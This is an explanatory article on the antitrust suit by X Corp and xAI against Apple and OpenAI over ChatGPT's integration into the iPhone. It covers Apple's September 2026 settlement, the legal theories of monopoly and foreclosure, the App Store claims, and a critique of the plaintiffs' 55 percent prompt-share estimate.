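# The September 2026 settlement between Apple and Elon Musk's X Corp and xAI, and the antitrust case that continues against OpenAI

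## Who sued whom, and over what?

In 2025 X Corp and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, brought an antitrust lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 14 September 2026 they moved to drop Apple from the lawsuit but kept their claims against OpenAI. They gave no reasons in the motion, Mike Scarcella reported in Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). Within days the judge refused OpenAI's request for the terms of the settlement, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

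In June 2024, Apple and OpenAI announced that Apple would build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. ChatGPT became the only chatbot built into the system, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over this agreement on 25 August 2025 in the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. The case, X Corp. v. Apple, No. 4:25-cv-00914, went to Judge Mark Pittman. In their 61-page complaint, the plaintiffs describe "two monopolists joining forces to ensure their continued dominance", as quoted in Curriden (2025), *Elon Musk Hires Carrington Coleman and NY Firm to Battle Apple, OpenAI*. The alleged monopolies are Apple's in smartphones and OpenAI's in generative AI chatbots, which answer requests with newly composed text or images. Both defendants deny the claims and maintain that their arrangement was never exclusive,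 according to Constantin (2026), *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*.

### The companies

X Corp runs X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI, named in the complaint as X.AI LLC, makes the chatbot Grok, a direct competitor of ChatGPT. Their stakes in the case differ somewhat. xAI wants iPhone owners to use Grok. X Corp wants to turn X into a "super app", one app that combines services such as messaging, payments and shopping and works the same way on any phone.

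Apple, OpenAI's partner, makes the iPhone and its operating system, iOS. It also runs the App Store, through which X and Grok, a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT, reach iPhone owners. The plaintiffs accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT inside iOS and of holding Grok back in the App Store.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The suit names three of its legal entities: OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC. Large companies spread their contracts, staff and assets over several entities, so a plaintiff who sues only one may win a judgment against the wrong one. For nearly every question in the case, the three count as a single defendant. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later left. OpenAI has called the lawsuit part of a pattern of harassment by him.

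### How xAI became SpaceXAI

Musk's companies have changed owners and names since they sued, which makes the news coverage harder to follow. In March 2025, five months before the lawsuit, xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. As a result, one parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., owned both plaintiffs when they sued. JURIST's report on the complaint reversed the relationship, calling xAI a subsidiary of X Corp. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought X.AI Holdings the winter after the lawsuit.

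The purchase of X took effect on 28 March 2025 and the purchase of X.AI Holdings on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. SpaceX classes both as deals between entities under common control, so Musk was on both sides of each. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its public offering in June 2026. From then on, the plaintiffs belonged to a listed company with outside shareholders, though Musk still controlled it.

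The company's account on X made the new name, SpaceXAI, official a month later, in early July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Musk had announced in May that xAI would stop existing as a separate company and that its products would carry the SpaceXAI brand, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克AI公司更名，正式变为SpaceXAI* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in Business Insider. Journalists covering the September settlement therefore used "SpaceXAI" for the company that had sued as xAI.

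The name may change again. On 4 October 2026 Musk agreed to a user's suggestion to rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no date, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). A new name would not change the plaintiffs, which are the company that makes Grok and the company that runs X. Both settled with Apple.

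### ChatGPT inside the iPhone

Apple released the integration in December 2024 with iOS 18.2. It is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, which then required an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPhone 16, according to MacRumors' *Everything Your iPhone Can Do With ChatGPT*. Many iPhone owners therefore could not use it when it launched.

iPhone users can reach ChatGPT in three places, most prominently through Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Siri answers what it can by itself and offers to pass a request to ChatGPT when its software predicts that ChatGPT would do better. The user can also ask for ChatGPT by name. MacDailyNews' *How to use Apple Intelligence and ChatGPT with Siri on iPhone* (2024) includes examples from Apple's user guide: a user opens a photo of fruit and asks what recipes would suit it, or opens a lease agreement as a PDF and asks for a summary. Siri sends the photo or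 document to ChatGPT with the question and presents the answer directly, so the user never has to open OpenAI's own app.

The second point of entry is Writing Tools, a menu that appears wherever a user can type. Its Compose command sends ChatGPT a description of the text the user wants and returns a draft. It can also produce images. The third point of entry is visual intelligence, which lets the user point the phone's camera at an object or place and ask ChatGPT about it.

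Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* says the extension is off by default and works without a ChatGPT account, though users who have one can connect it. Once the user turns the extension on, Siri asks for confirmation before sending a question to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help pages, users can skip that step by beginning a request with "Ask ChatGPT" or by switching off the confirmation in the settings. Siri still asks permission before sending a file.

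Both sides in the lawsuit can use these details. A feature that starts switched off and needs the user's permission before it acts looks less like a way to lock users in. But users who have agreed once can reach ChatGPT from the voice assistant, the keyboard and the camera, whereas to use Grok they have to leave what they are doing and open a separate app. How many people this difference sways is a question of fact, and answering it requires evidence beyond the settings.

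According to the complaint, Apple pays OpenAI no fee for using ChatGPT. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's reward is access to Siri requests, which Siri can pass to ChatGPT but not to any competing chatbot.

Apple has since rebuilt Siri. In June, Mendes's *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (2026) described a new Siri AI app in iOS 27, the 2026 version, that opens with Apple's own assistant and lets the user switch to ChatGPT. On the day of the motion to drop Apple, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that a programmer had found hidden code in iOS 27 that would let Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, appear in Siri in the same way as ChatGPT. The code is good evidence of what Apple has designed the system to allow, but weaker evidence of what Apple will release, and ChatGPT was still the built-in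 extension at that point.

### What antitrust law forbids

The plaintiffs sue mainly under the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890. They also bring a claim under the Texas Business and Commerce Code, which similarly bans agreements in restraint of trade.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A violation requires at least two independent parties. Read literally, the section would outlaw almost every contract, because a buyer who commits to one seller turns away the others. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, are unlawful without further inquiry. For most others, including a typical exclusive deal between a supplier and a distributor, the court weighs the effects. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition.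 The defendant may then show a legitimate benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can respond that the same benefit was achievable with less harm.

A single company can violate Section 2, which deals with monopoly. Being large is lawful, and so is a monopoly won with a better product. A company commits monopolization when it has monopoly power and gains or keeps that power by shutting rivals out. Section 2 also covers attempts, where a company intends to gain a monopoly this way and comes dangerously close, and conspiracies, where two or more parties agree to monopolize and act on the agreement.

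Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and a court can measure it only within a relevant market, the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes. Under one common test, a product belongs in the market if a small but lasting price rise on the others would drive enough customers to it to make the rise unprofitable. According to JURIST, the plaintiffs put Apple's share of US smartphones at 65 percent and OpenAI's share of generative AI chatbots at 80 percent. Both figures depend on how the market is defined. If people treat ordinary search engines as substitutes for chatbots, for example, OpenAI's share is smaller. Even a large share is weak evidence of monopoly power if new competitors can enter the market easily.

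The plaintiffs allege foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of some of the customers or inputs they need to compete. Suppose a town has forty cafés, and one agrees to serve only a certain roaster's coffee for a year in return for a discount. Other roasters can still sell to the remaining thirty-nine and bid for the fortieth next year, so the contract is almost certainly lawful. Now suppose the roaster already supplies most of the town and signs ten-year versions of the same contract with thirty-six of the cafés. A new roaster with better coffee has only four cafés to sell to and may never grow large enough to bring its costs down. That arrangement may well be unlawful, even though each café signed willingly and got its discount.

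The plaintiffs treat the iPhone as if it accounted for most of the ways a chatbot can reach users. But an iPhone owner could download Grok from the App Store at any time, and a chatbot can also reach people through a web browser or another make of phone. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that being built into the operating system is worth so much more than being in the App Store that rivals without it cannot make up the difference.

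The plaintiffs relied on United States v. Microsoft, which a federal appeals court decided in 2001, as a precedent. Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers, and it made exclusive arrangements with internet service providers that kept a competing web browser away from many users. The court held that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly. The case appeals to the plaintiffs because the browser threatened Microsoft without being an operating system itself, since it might have made the choice of operating system matter less. They contend that AI poses a similar threat to the iPhone. The precedent gives them a legal theory, but they still have to prove that Apple and OpenAI did something comparable.

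### What the plaintiffs asked for

X Corp and xAI asked for a permanent injunction, a court order barring Apple and OpenAI from continuing the conduct alleged in the complaint. They also asked for damages, and put their losses in the billions of dollars.

Such claims are unusually risky for defendants because US antitrust law awards a successful private plaintiff treble damages, or three times the loss it proves. Congress chose this rule to encourage private companies to bring cases that are slow and expensive to prove, but it also gives defendants a strong reason to settle.

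To collect damages, the plaintiffs must prove antitrust injury, meaning a loss caused by a reduction in competition. Showing that Grok has fewer users than it would have had without the integration agreement is not enough, because the Sherman Act does not compensate a company for losing customers to a better or more convenient product. When the case began, JURIST listed this requirement among the significant hurdles for xAI. It is particularly awkward here because the convenience of asking ChatGPT through Siri benefits users and, on the plaintiffs' theory, is also how Apple and OpenAI kept Grok out.

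## What did the plaintiffs accuse Apple of doing?

The plaintiffs complained about Siri and the App Store, and they also offered a theory of why a phone maker would want to hold chatbots back. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025), Judge Pittman let the claims against Apple go ahead in November 2025 without explaining why. Apple settled before he or a jury had decided whether the claims were true. As Constantin pointed out, a voluntary dismissal is not a finding, so the settlement does not establish whether Apple did anything wrong.

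### The super-app theory

The plaintiffs took much of their theory from the US Justice Department, which sued Apple in March 2024 for monopolizing smartphones. In *Opinion*, Julien Neals (2025), the judge in that case, described how super apps are relevant. A super app hosts many smaller programs, known as mini programs. Developers write these in standard programming languages that any make of phone can run. Someone who does most things inside a super app can therefore replace their phone with a cheaper one and carry on as before.

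X Corp and xAI extended this argument to chatbots. They argued that better chatbots make super apps more useful, and that useful super apps make phones more interchangeable. Apple would then have to work harder to keep its customers, so they claimed it benefits from holding chatbots back. They said Grok was a particular threat to Apple because X Corp, xAI's sister company, wants to build a super app.

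A good chatbot would plausibly improve a super app. A user could ask for a taxi to the airport in plain words, and the chatbot could pick the right mini program and fill in the details. But super apps such as KakaoTalk in South Korea and Alipay in China grew large before ChatGPT existed, so the plaintiffs could argue only that weaker chatbots make super apps worse, not that a super app needs a strong chatbot to succeed. X was also not yet a super app when they sued, so to recover losses related to super apps, X Corp would have had to prove that X would have become one if Apple had behaved differently.

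There is better evidence that super apps make it easier to leave the iPhone, and some of it comes from Apple. The Justice Department quotes an Apple manager who warned that letting super apps become people's main gateway to games, cars and payments would "let the barbarians in at the gate", because popular mini programs reduce the "stickiness" of iOS, meaning its hold on users. Neals had to accept the quotation as true at that stage of the case. If the quotation is accurate and in context, at least one Apple manager believed that super apps make it easier to leave the iPhone, as the plaintiffs claim.

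However, a court cannot tell from one manager's belief how large the effect is. Someone who leaves the iPhone has to learn a new interface, move contacts and other data, and replace apps, subscriptions and accessories. A super app removes only some of these obstacles. For instance, it does not make an Apple Watch work with an Android phone.

xAI went looking for evidence of the effect abroad. In the days after Pittman let the case proceed, it sought documents from the companies behind KakaoTalk and Alipay, arguing that super apps help customers to switch phones, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. Such companies might know whether their heaviest users change phones more often than other people do. But South Korea's Supreme Court rejected the request for Kakao's documents, and Singapore refused four more, which covered Gojek, Grab, GrabTaxi and WeChat, as MacTech (2026) reported. Requests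 in China, Indonesia, Japan, India and Vietnam were still pending at the start of June 2026.

Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers called the requests part of a fishing expedition. 9to5Mac reported that xAI had asked for whole categories of documents, on subjects from in-app payments to customers' switching behaviour, although the rules call for specific documents. South Korea had also objected to the breadth of the request. These refusals deprived the plaintiffs of some of the most useful evidence on whether super apps loosen Apple's hold on its customers, but they don't settle that question.

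The weakest part of the theory is the claim that Apple gains by holding chatbots back. A good chatbot is a reason to buy a phone, and Google builds its own, Gemini, into Android, so Apple risks losing customers if AI on the iPhone is poor. If Apple feared chatbots, putting the most popular one inside Siri would be a strange risk. The plaintiffs could answer that Apple gets the AI features it needs from one partner while other chatbot companies stay small. But this holds only if OpenAI is less likely than Musk to turn its chatbot into a super app, and OpenAI has much the same commercial reasons to try.

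The plaintiffs also had to claim both that iPhone owners are so reluctant to switch phones that Apple can offer them a narrower choice of chatbots without losing them, and that a super app could persuade them to switch. These claims are in tension, but both can be true because a super app would make switching easier. A court would need to know how hard switching is now and how much easier a super app would make it.

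The Justice Department has less to prove because it accuses Apple of restricting super apps directly. It says Apple made them show mini programs in a plain text list, forbade them to sort mini programs into categories, and blocked mini programs from using Apple's in-app payment system or any other. X Corp and xAI complained mostly about how Apple treated chatbots, so they had to show both that Apple had weakened chatbots and that super apps suffered as a result.

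Another part of the Justice Department's suit, about cloud streaming, arguably fits chatbots better. In cloud streaming, a remote server does the heavy computing and the phone displays the result. The department says this would let people use demanding games and interactive AI services on cheap phones. It quotes an internal Apple message about a future in which someone could buy an Android phone for 25 dollars at a garage sale and it "works fine". The message was about cloud gaming, but ChatGPT and Grok also do their heavy computing on remote servers, so Apple might have reason to fear them even if nobody builds a successful super app in the United States.

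Apple's lawyers called the antitrust claims "speculation on top of speculation" in their motion of 30 September 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025). This is a harsh but not unfair description of the super-app theory, because the harm to X Corp depended on every step in the theory being true. Each step is believable, and the plaintiffs had some evidence for the one about switching phones.

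### Apple's power over smartphones

To win their monopolization claim against Apple, the plaintiffs also had to prove that it had monopoly power over smartphones. They cited Apple's 65 percent share of the US market and alleged that 89 percent of iPhone owners replace their phone with another iPhone, that Apple has raised its prices, and that other companies have tried to enter the market and failed. The Justice Department makes very similar allegations about Apple's share, its repeat customers and the failed entrants in its own suit against Apple. Neals refused to dismiss that suit on 30 June 2025, and the ruling is a good guide to how a court might treat the same evidence.

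Apple told Judge Neals that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power in a company with less than 75 percent of a market. The Justice Department replied that, under his federal appeals court's precedents, a share significantly larger than 55 percent could be enough. Neals found that courts in his circuit had accepted 60 percent or more as support for an inference of monopoly power, so 65 percent was enough for the suit to continue. Judge Pittman, who sits in Texas under a different appeals court, would not have had to follow that ruling.

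Apple also argued that the Justice Department should measure market share by phones sold instead of revenue. Counting revenue gives Apple a larger share because iPhones are expensive. In an example with invented prices, Americans buy 50 iPhones at $900 each and 50 other phones at $480 each. Apple sells half the phones but takes in $45,000 of the $69,000 spent, or 65 percent. Revenue may still be the better measure if cheap phones put little pressure on Apple's prices. Neals left the question for later, when both sides would have evidence from experts.

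The two sides also disagreed about whether the market should be limited to the United States. Apple said that this limit hides the worldwide lead of Android phones. Neals answered that the market depends on where buyers can reasonably look for a phone. A phone from abroad may not work properly with an American carrier or have a valid warranty, and American retailers offer promotions that foreign ones do not. He found it plausible that the United States is a separate market, which is bad for Apple because its share is much higher there than worldwide.

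The 89 percent figure could mean that iPhone owners like their phones or that switching is too much trouble. Keeping customers by satisfying them does not violate antitrust law. To judge how much each reason matters, a court would want to know how many owners considered another phone, why they rejected it, and what they did when Apple raised its prices. The Justice Department also says that fewer than one in ten smartphone buyers in the United States is buying a first smartphone. Competitors must therefore win most of their new customers from each other and from Apple, and anything that makes switching harder protects the leading company.

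Price rises alone are also weak evidence of monopoly power. Under the test that Neals applied, a company has monopoly power if it can profitably raise prices without causing competitors to expand their output and drive prices back down. An iPhone's price may rise because the phone is better or costs more to make. When Apple raised iPad and MacBook prices in June 2026, it blamed the rising cost of memory and storage chips, and it did not raise iPhone prices, according to The Irish Times' *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case* (2026). The plaintiffs would have needed to show that iPhone prices rose by more than costs and quality could explain.

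The Justice Department says Amazon, Microsoft, HTC and LG failed to establish themselves in smartphones. It says a new entrant needs scarce, expensive components and agreements with the mobile carriers, which sell most smartphones in the United States. Apple points out that Samsung and Google are still powerful competitors, and that nobody has alleged they couldn't make more phones if Apple charged too much. This is probably Apple's best argument on monopoly power. Neals thought it belonged at summary judgment, when a court examines the evidence. In this early ruling, he had to assume the Justice Department's factual allegations were true.

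Apple denied those allegations in its *Answer to First Amended Complaint* (2025). It says that it has not monopolized the smartphone market or ever tried or intended to, and that the law does not require it to design the iPhone as its rivals would prefer. Apple has also asked for records from Samsung to show how competitive the market is and how often people switch between platforms, 9to5Mac reported in 2026.

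### The App Store

On 11 August 2025, two weeks before his companies sued, Musk asked in a post on X why Apple refused to put X or Grok in the App Store's "Must Have" section, according to Fortune's *Musk says he's suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok* (2025). He also said that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place in the App Store, and promised that xAI would take immediate legal action. The next morning, ChatGPT ranked first among free apps in the United States, Grok sixth and Gemini 57th (Fortune, 2025).

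Musk's claim about first place was wrong. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek led the App Store charts in early 2025, and the AI search app Perplexity reached first place in India that July, according to Analytics Insight's *Apple Rejects Musk’s Bias Claims, Says AI App Store Rankings are Fair*. Data from the research firm Sensor Tower and users' screenshots suggest that Grok was briefly the top free app in February, after xAI stopped charging for it. All this happened after Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone. Fortune (2025) reported that X users and Grok brought up DeepSeek and Perplexity in response to Musk's post. Gemini later overtook ChatGPT, according to heise online's *Competition at the top of the charts*.

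These examples do not rule out that Apple gave ChatGPT an advantage without making it unbeatable. The plaintiffs did not need to prove Musk's stronger claim to win.

In their complaint, the plaintiffs gave a more specific example from 24 August 2025, the day before they sued. X ranked first among free News apps and Grok ranked second among Productivity apps, but neither was on Apple's "Must-Have Apps" list. Dropbox, a file-storage app, was on the list although it ranked 24th in Productivity.

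The example shows that Apple did not simply fill the list with the most popular app in each category. This helps the plaintiffs because it means that someone at Apple, or a process Apple controls, chose apps on other grounds, but it does not show what those grounds were. An editor might pick Dropbox because most people with a new phone need somewhere to store files, or because the list already has enough apps of another kind. An editor may also prefer apps that have been popular for years to apps that may top a chart only briefly.

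The comparison with Dropbox also leaves out the 21 Productivity apps ranked between Grok, in second place, and Dropbox, in 24th. If most of them were missing from the list too, Grok's absence was not unusual, but the plaintiffs would have a much better case if Apple had included nearly all of them. Apple's treatment of other chatbots would also be useful evidence. A list that regularly featured ChatGPT but never Gemini, Claude or Grok would suggest that Apple was favouring its partner, while one that featured several of these chatbots would suggest a problem specific to Grok, or none at all.

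Other apps on the list suggest that Apple wanted variety. In August 2025 it included TikTok for social media, Tinder for dating and Duolingo for language lessons, according to PhoneArena's *Apple responds to Musk's lawsuit threat over the App Store*. X Corp could reasonably complain that Apple had recommended TikTok, a competitor. But TikTok has no part in the agreement with OpenAI, and Apple gains nothing obvious under the super-app theory by choosing it over X.

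Musk said in his posts that Apple's rankings were unfair, yet the plaintiffs used those same rankings to show how popular X and Grok were. They could reconcile the two by accepting the charts as roughly accurate while accusing Apple of bias in its recommendations and search results. Apple sets the order of the results when a user searches for "AI chatbot", and few people scroll far. According to the news site Parameter, Apple denied in its motion that it deliberately pushed competing AI apps or super apps down the search results.

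The day after Musk's posts, Apple said publicly that it ranks AI apps fairly and by objective criteria, Ali Salman reported for the technology site Wccftech. That claim is hard to check because Apple does not disclose the details of its criteria. In discovery, the plaintiffs could have asked for editors' messages, their instructions and the history of the list. A message telling an editor to keep Grok off the list because of the deal with OpenAI would be far stronger evidence than any single day's rankings.

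The plaintiffs also accused Apple of delaying its review of updates to the Grok app. Developers cannot publish an app in the App Store without Apple's approval, so a slow review can leave users with an old version while a competitor already offers new features. This would be serious for a chatbot because AI companies release improvements so often. But reviews can also take longer for innocent reasons, such as a new feature that raises questions about safety or payments. A fair test would compare Grok's review times with those for updates of similar size and kind to ChatGPT and other chatbots over the same months. Apple holds the records for all of them, so this allegation would have been easier to test than the one about the list. Apple's lawyers rejected the claim of favouritism in general.

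Proving favouritism would not necessarily have won the case, because American companies are mostly free to choose whom they do business with. Apple similarly argued that antitrust law does not oblige it to partner with every chatbot regardless of quality, privacy or safety. It also said that it did nothing wrong by choosing OpenAI first and that it intended to add other chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025). The Supreme Court has recognised a narrow exception where a company gives up short-term profit to harm a smaller competitor, but it has described the leading case on that exception as at or near the outer limit of the law.

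Apple tried the same defence against the Justice Department, and Neals rejected it. He held that the department was complaining about restrictions on app developers and phone users, not about a refusal to deal with other phone makers. X Corp and xAI could have used this reasoning for the alleged delays, because every developer must pass Apple's review. It would have helped them less with the "Must-Have" list, where Apple withheld a recommendation but anyone could still download X and Grok from the store.

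### The Justice Department's suit continues

A court may still decide whether Apple has unlawfully held back super apps. The Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia are suing Apple in New Jersey. They accuse it of restricting super apps and cloud streaming, as well as messaging apps, smartwatches and digital wallets that would make it easier to use another phone. Judge Neals looked at Apple's alleged conduct as a whole rather than at each restriction in isolation, so the government could win even if its evidence on super apps turned out to be weak.

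A judgment in the New Jersey suit could settle whether Apple has monopoly power over smartphones and whether super apps threaten that power. It would not settle whether Apple mistreated Grok, because the suit is about Apple's rules for mini programs, not the "Must-Have" list or the choice of ChatGPT for Siri.

The Justice Department's case against Apple may also end without a judgment. According to The Irish Times, by July 2026 Apple had made several settlement offers that year, and talks were at an early stage. Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ over its iPhone* that the Trump administration's antitrust chief was pushing to resolve cases inherited from earlier administrations quickly. If the federal government settles, the states can try to continue alone, since they are plaintiffs in their own right. If they settle too, Apple will have ended both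 suits without a ruling on the super-app theory.

The two sides are still fighting over evidence. In August 2026 a court-appointed special master, who helps manage the case, refused to reconsider an order that lets Apple see how the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies buy smartphones, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Get Rethink On Apple Peek Into Fed Phone-Buying*. Apple could use these records to argue that large buyers compare iPhones with other phones and can switch between them. In October, three months after the July talks, the parties reached an impasse over newer documents. The Justice Department thinks important evidence may have emerged in the past year, after document collection ended, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026).

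### Europe's rules for virtual assistants

The European Union could instead address a phone maker's choice of chatbot through its Digital Markets Act. The Act places duties on the largest technology companies in advance, so the European Commission does not first have to prove that a company has monopolized a market. It covers ten kinds of service, including operating systems, app stores and virtual assistants such as Siri, but the duties apply to a service only after the Commission has designated it. Constantin noted in the report on the Texas dismissal that the Commission had never designated a virtual assistant as of 14 September 2026.

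In March 2026, European commercial broadcasters asked the Commission to change this by designating smart television systems and assistants including Siri. A service normally comes under the Act when it passes certain thresholds, such as a minimum number of users. The Commission can also designate an important service that does not meet them, as it did with iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, and the broadcasters asked it to use that power.

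On 28 April the Commission published its first review of the Act. It found that the law was well suited to the rise of AI and didn't need amending, so it did not add AI as a separate category. The virtual-assistant category remains one possible way to regulate how Siri chooses among chatbots.

Designating Siri would not necessarily give xAI what it wanted from Apple, even in Europe. Several of the Act's duties stop a company from favouring its own products, but ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, not Apple. The Commission would have to work out how far those duties protect Grok when Apple favours a partner's product.

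## How was the agreement with OpenAI said to harm other chatbots?

The remaining claims against OpenAI rest mainly on prompts, the questions and instructions that people give a chatbot. The plaintiffs say AI companies improve their chatbots by learning from prompts, and that the integration agreement gave ChatGPT a huge supply that no competitor could reach. They argue that more prompts make ChatGPT better, which attracts more users, who then send more prompts, while Grok and the other chatbots fall further behind. In the complaint, they estimate that the agreement kept ChatGPT's competitors from reaching up to 55 percent of chatbot prompts.

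Much of this is plausible, and a federal judge has accepted a similar argument about Google's search engine. But the 55 percent figure is almost certainly far too high, and the plaintiffs have trouble showing that the agreement was exclusive.

### OpenAI's share of the chatbot market

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI has at least 80 percent of the market for generative AI chatbots. Even a lower share might support the claim of attempted monopolization.

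ChatGPT's market share depends on how it is measured. Suppose 100 people use chatbots, 80 using ChatGPT and 60 using Gemini, with 40 using both. ChatGPT reaches 80 percent of the users but has only 57 percent of the 140 user accounts. Its share of revenue would be different again, because revenue leaves out people who use the free versions. The best measure for the plaintiffs' theory would be the number of prompts each chatbot receives, but AI companies rarely publish comparable figures.

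The web traffic firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received a little under two-thirds of visits to the main chatbots' websites in January 2026, down from well over four-fifths a year earlier. Gemini had climbed to about a fifth, while Grok had only a few percent. These figures cover the whole world and leave out phone apps, so they are weak evidence of how Americans use chatbots on their iPhones. A visit can also range from one short question to an afternoon's work. Still, the figures suggest that 80 percent was a reasonable estimate for early 2025 but is too high for 2026.

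Gemini's growth helps OpenAI's defense in one way, because a company with a secure monopoly does not usually lose that much of the market in a year. But Google can offer Gemini to users through Android and its search engine. The plaintiffs could therefore cite Gemini as evidence that a chatbot needs this kind of access to catch up with ChatGPT, and argue that Grok cannot get it on the iPhone.

The boundaries of the chatbot market are also changing. Search engines now write answers to questions that people used to take to a chatbot, and Apple has turned Siri into something like a chatbot. The reviewer Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, concluded after a month with iOS 27 that Siri's new abilities would pose a serious threat to OpenAI. If this prediction proves right, Apple is becoming one of OpenAI's main competitors as well as its most important distributor, and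 defining the market without Siri will overstate OpenAI's power.

### How much are the prompts worth?

An AI company can learn from prompts in several ways. It can train new models on past conversations, or ask users to rate answers and train the model to give more of the kind they like. Its engineers can also look for requests that the chatbot handles badly, and test two versions on different users to see which works better.

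When people use ChatGPT through Siri without an account, Apple says OpenAI may not store their requests or use them to train its models. If a user connects a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's ordinary terms apply, and OpenAI can train on the conversations unless the user has opted out. The plaintiffs' argument about training data therefore depends heavily on how many iPhone owners connect an account. If few do, OpenAI could get very little training data from Siri even if ChatGPT answers many Siri requests.

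The prompts OpenAI can use also vary in value. A company that already has billions of conversations gains little from another million recipe requests and learns more from long, difficult tasks, which people are less likely to give to a voice assistant. A small chatbot company might gain much more from the same recipe requests, because it has seen fewer of them. So the plaintiffs could concede that Siri's prompts barely improved ChatGPT and still argue that Grok needed them.

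But xAI has other sources of data. It can train Grok on posts from X and offer Grok to X's users directly. DeepSeek's rise to the top of the App Store also shows that a company can build a popular chatbot without prompts from Siri, though its success was too brief to show whether it's harder to keep one popular without them.

The agreement could also help ChatGPT without any training. Someone who first tries ChatGPT through Siri may get used to it, install the app and eventually pay for a subscription. This seems to me the more likely way for Grok to lose users because of the integration, but such losses are also harder to distinguish from ordinary competition.

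The best precedent for the argument about prompts is the US government's case against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. About half of all US searches went through these defaults. Mehta found that the agreements deprived competing search engines of the searches they needed to improve, and that Google's larger volume of searches helped it stay ahead. X Corp and xAI make a very similar argument about chatbots.

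The facts are less favourable to X and xAI than they were to the government in the Google search case, though. Google was the default in the iPhone's browser, whereas the ChatGPT extension is off until the user turns it on. Google also paid more than $26 billion for its defaults in 2021 alone, which gave Apple a strong reason not to favour another search engine. And Judge Mehta had years of evidence on how search engines use data. It is less clear how much a modern chatbot improves with each additional prompt, since its makers also rely on expert-written examples, text generated by other models, and automatic checks of answers in mathematics and programming.

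xAI should have some of the evidence on this. Its records might show how much Grok improved as its number of users grew, and whether its engineers ever thought a shortage of prompts was holding them back. In a brief of 2 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) complained that xAI had not yet produced a single internal document about the merits of its claims. OpenAI said it had received nothing with which to test the claim about training data, or the claim that chatbot companies face barriers to entry.

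OpenAI also submitted a sworn statement from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said he and Musk had discussed Grok's performance relative to its competitors in messages that Musk set to delete themselves within a week. This account is one-sided, since OpenAI was asking the court to penalise the plaintiffs and the witness now works for OpenAI. But if the messages are gone, some of the most candid explanations of why Grok was behind may be lost.

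### Where the 55 percent comes from

The plaintiffs compare Siri's 1.5 billion requests a day with all the prompts that people send to chatbots. They add the two together and work out Siri's share of the total. If 1.5 billion is 55 percent, the total must be about 2.73 billion, which leaves about 1.23 billion prompts a day for chatbots:

1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1.23) = 0.55

This treats every request to Siri as one that a chatbot could have answered. But people also use Siri to set timers, call their relatives, play music and turn off the lights. Siri does these things itself and would have no reason to pass them to Grok even if Apple had integrated every chatbot. By writing "up to", the plaintiffs acknowledge that the true figure could be lower, but the phrase doesn't indicate how much lower it is likely to be.

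Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one Siri request in ten is suitable for a chatbot. That would be 150 million requests a day. Added to the same 1.23 billion chatbot prompts, they make up 11 percent of the total:

0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 1.23) = 0.11

The other number in the calculation, the total number of chatbot prompts, also looks wrong. In July 2025, a month before the plaintiffs sued, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT alone was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day, twice what the complaint implies for all chatbots. If ChatGPT had 80 percent of the market, as the plaintiffs allege, all chatbots together would have received about 3.1 billion a day. The table shows the result for both totals and for several hypothetical shares of suitable Siri requests.

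| Siri requests suitable for a chatbot (hypothetical, except the first row, which is the plaintiffs' assumption) | Number a day | Share of total with 1.23 billion other prompts | Share of total with 3.1 billion other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.5 billion | 55 percent | 32 percent |
| 50 percent | 750 million | 38 percent | 19 percent |
| 25 percent | 375 million | 23 percent | 11 percent |
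| 10 percent | 150 million | 11 percent | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | 75 million | 6 percent | 2 percent |

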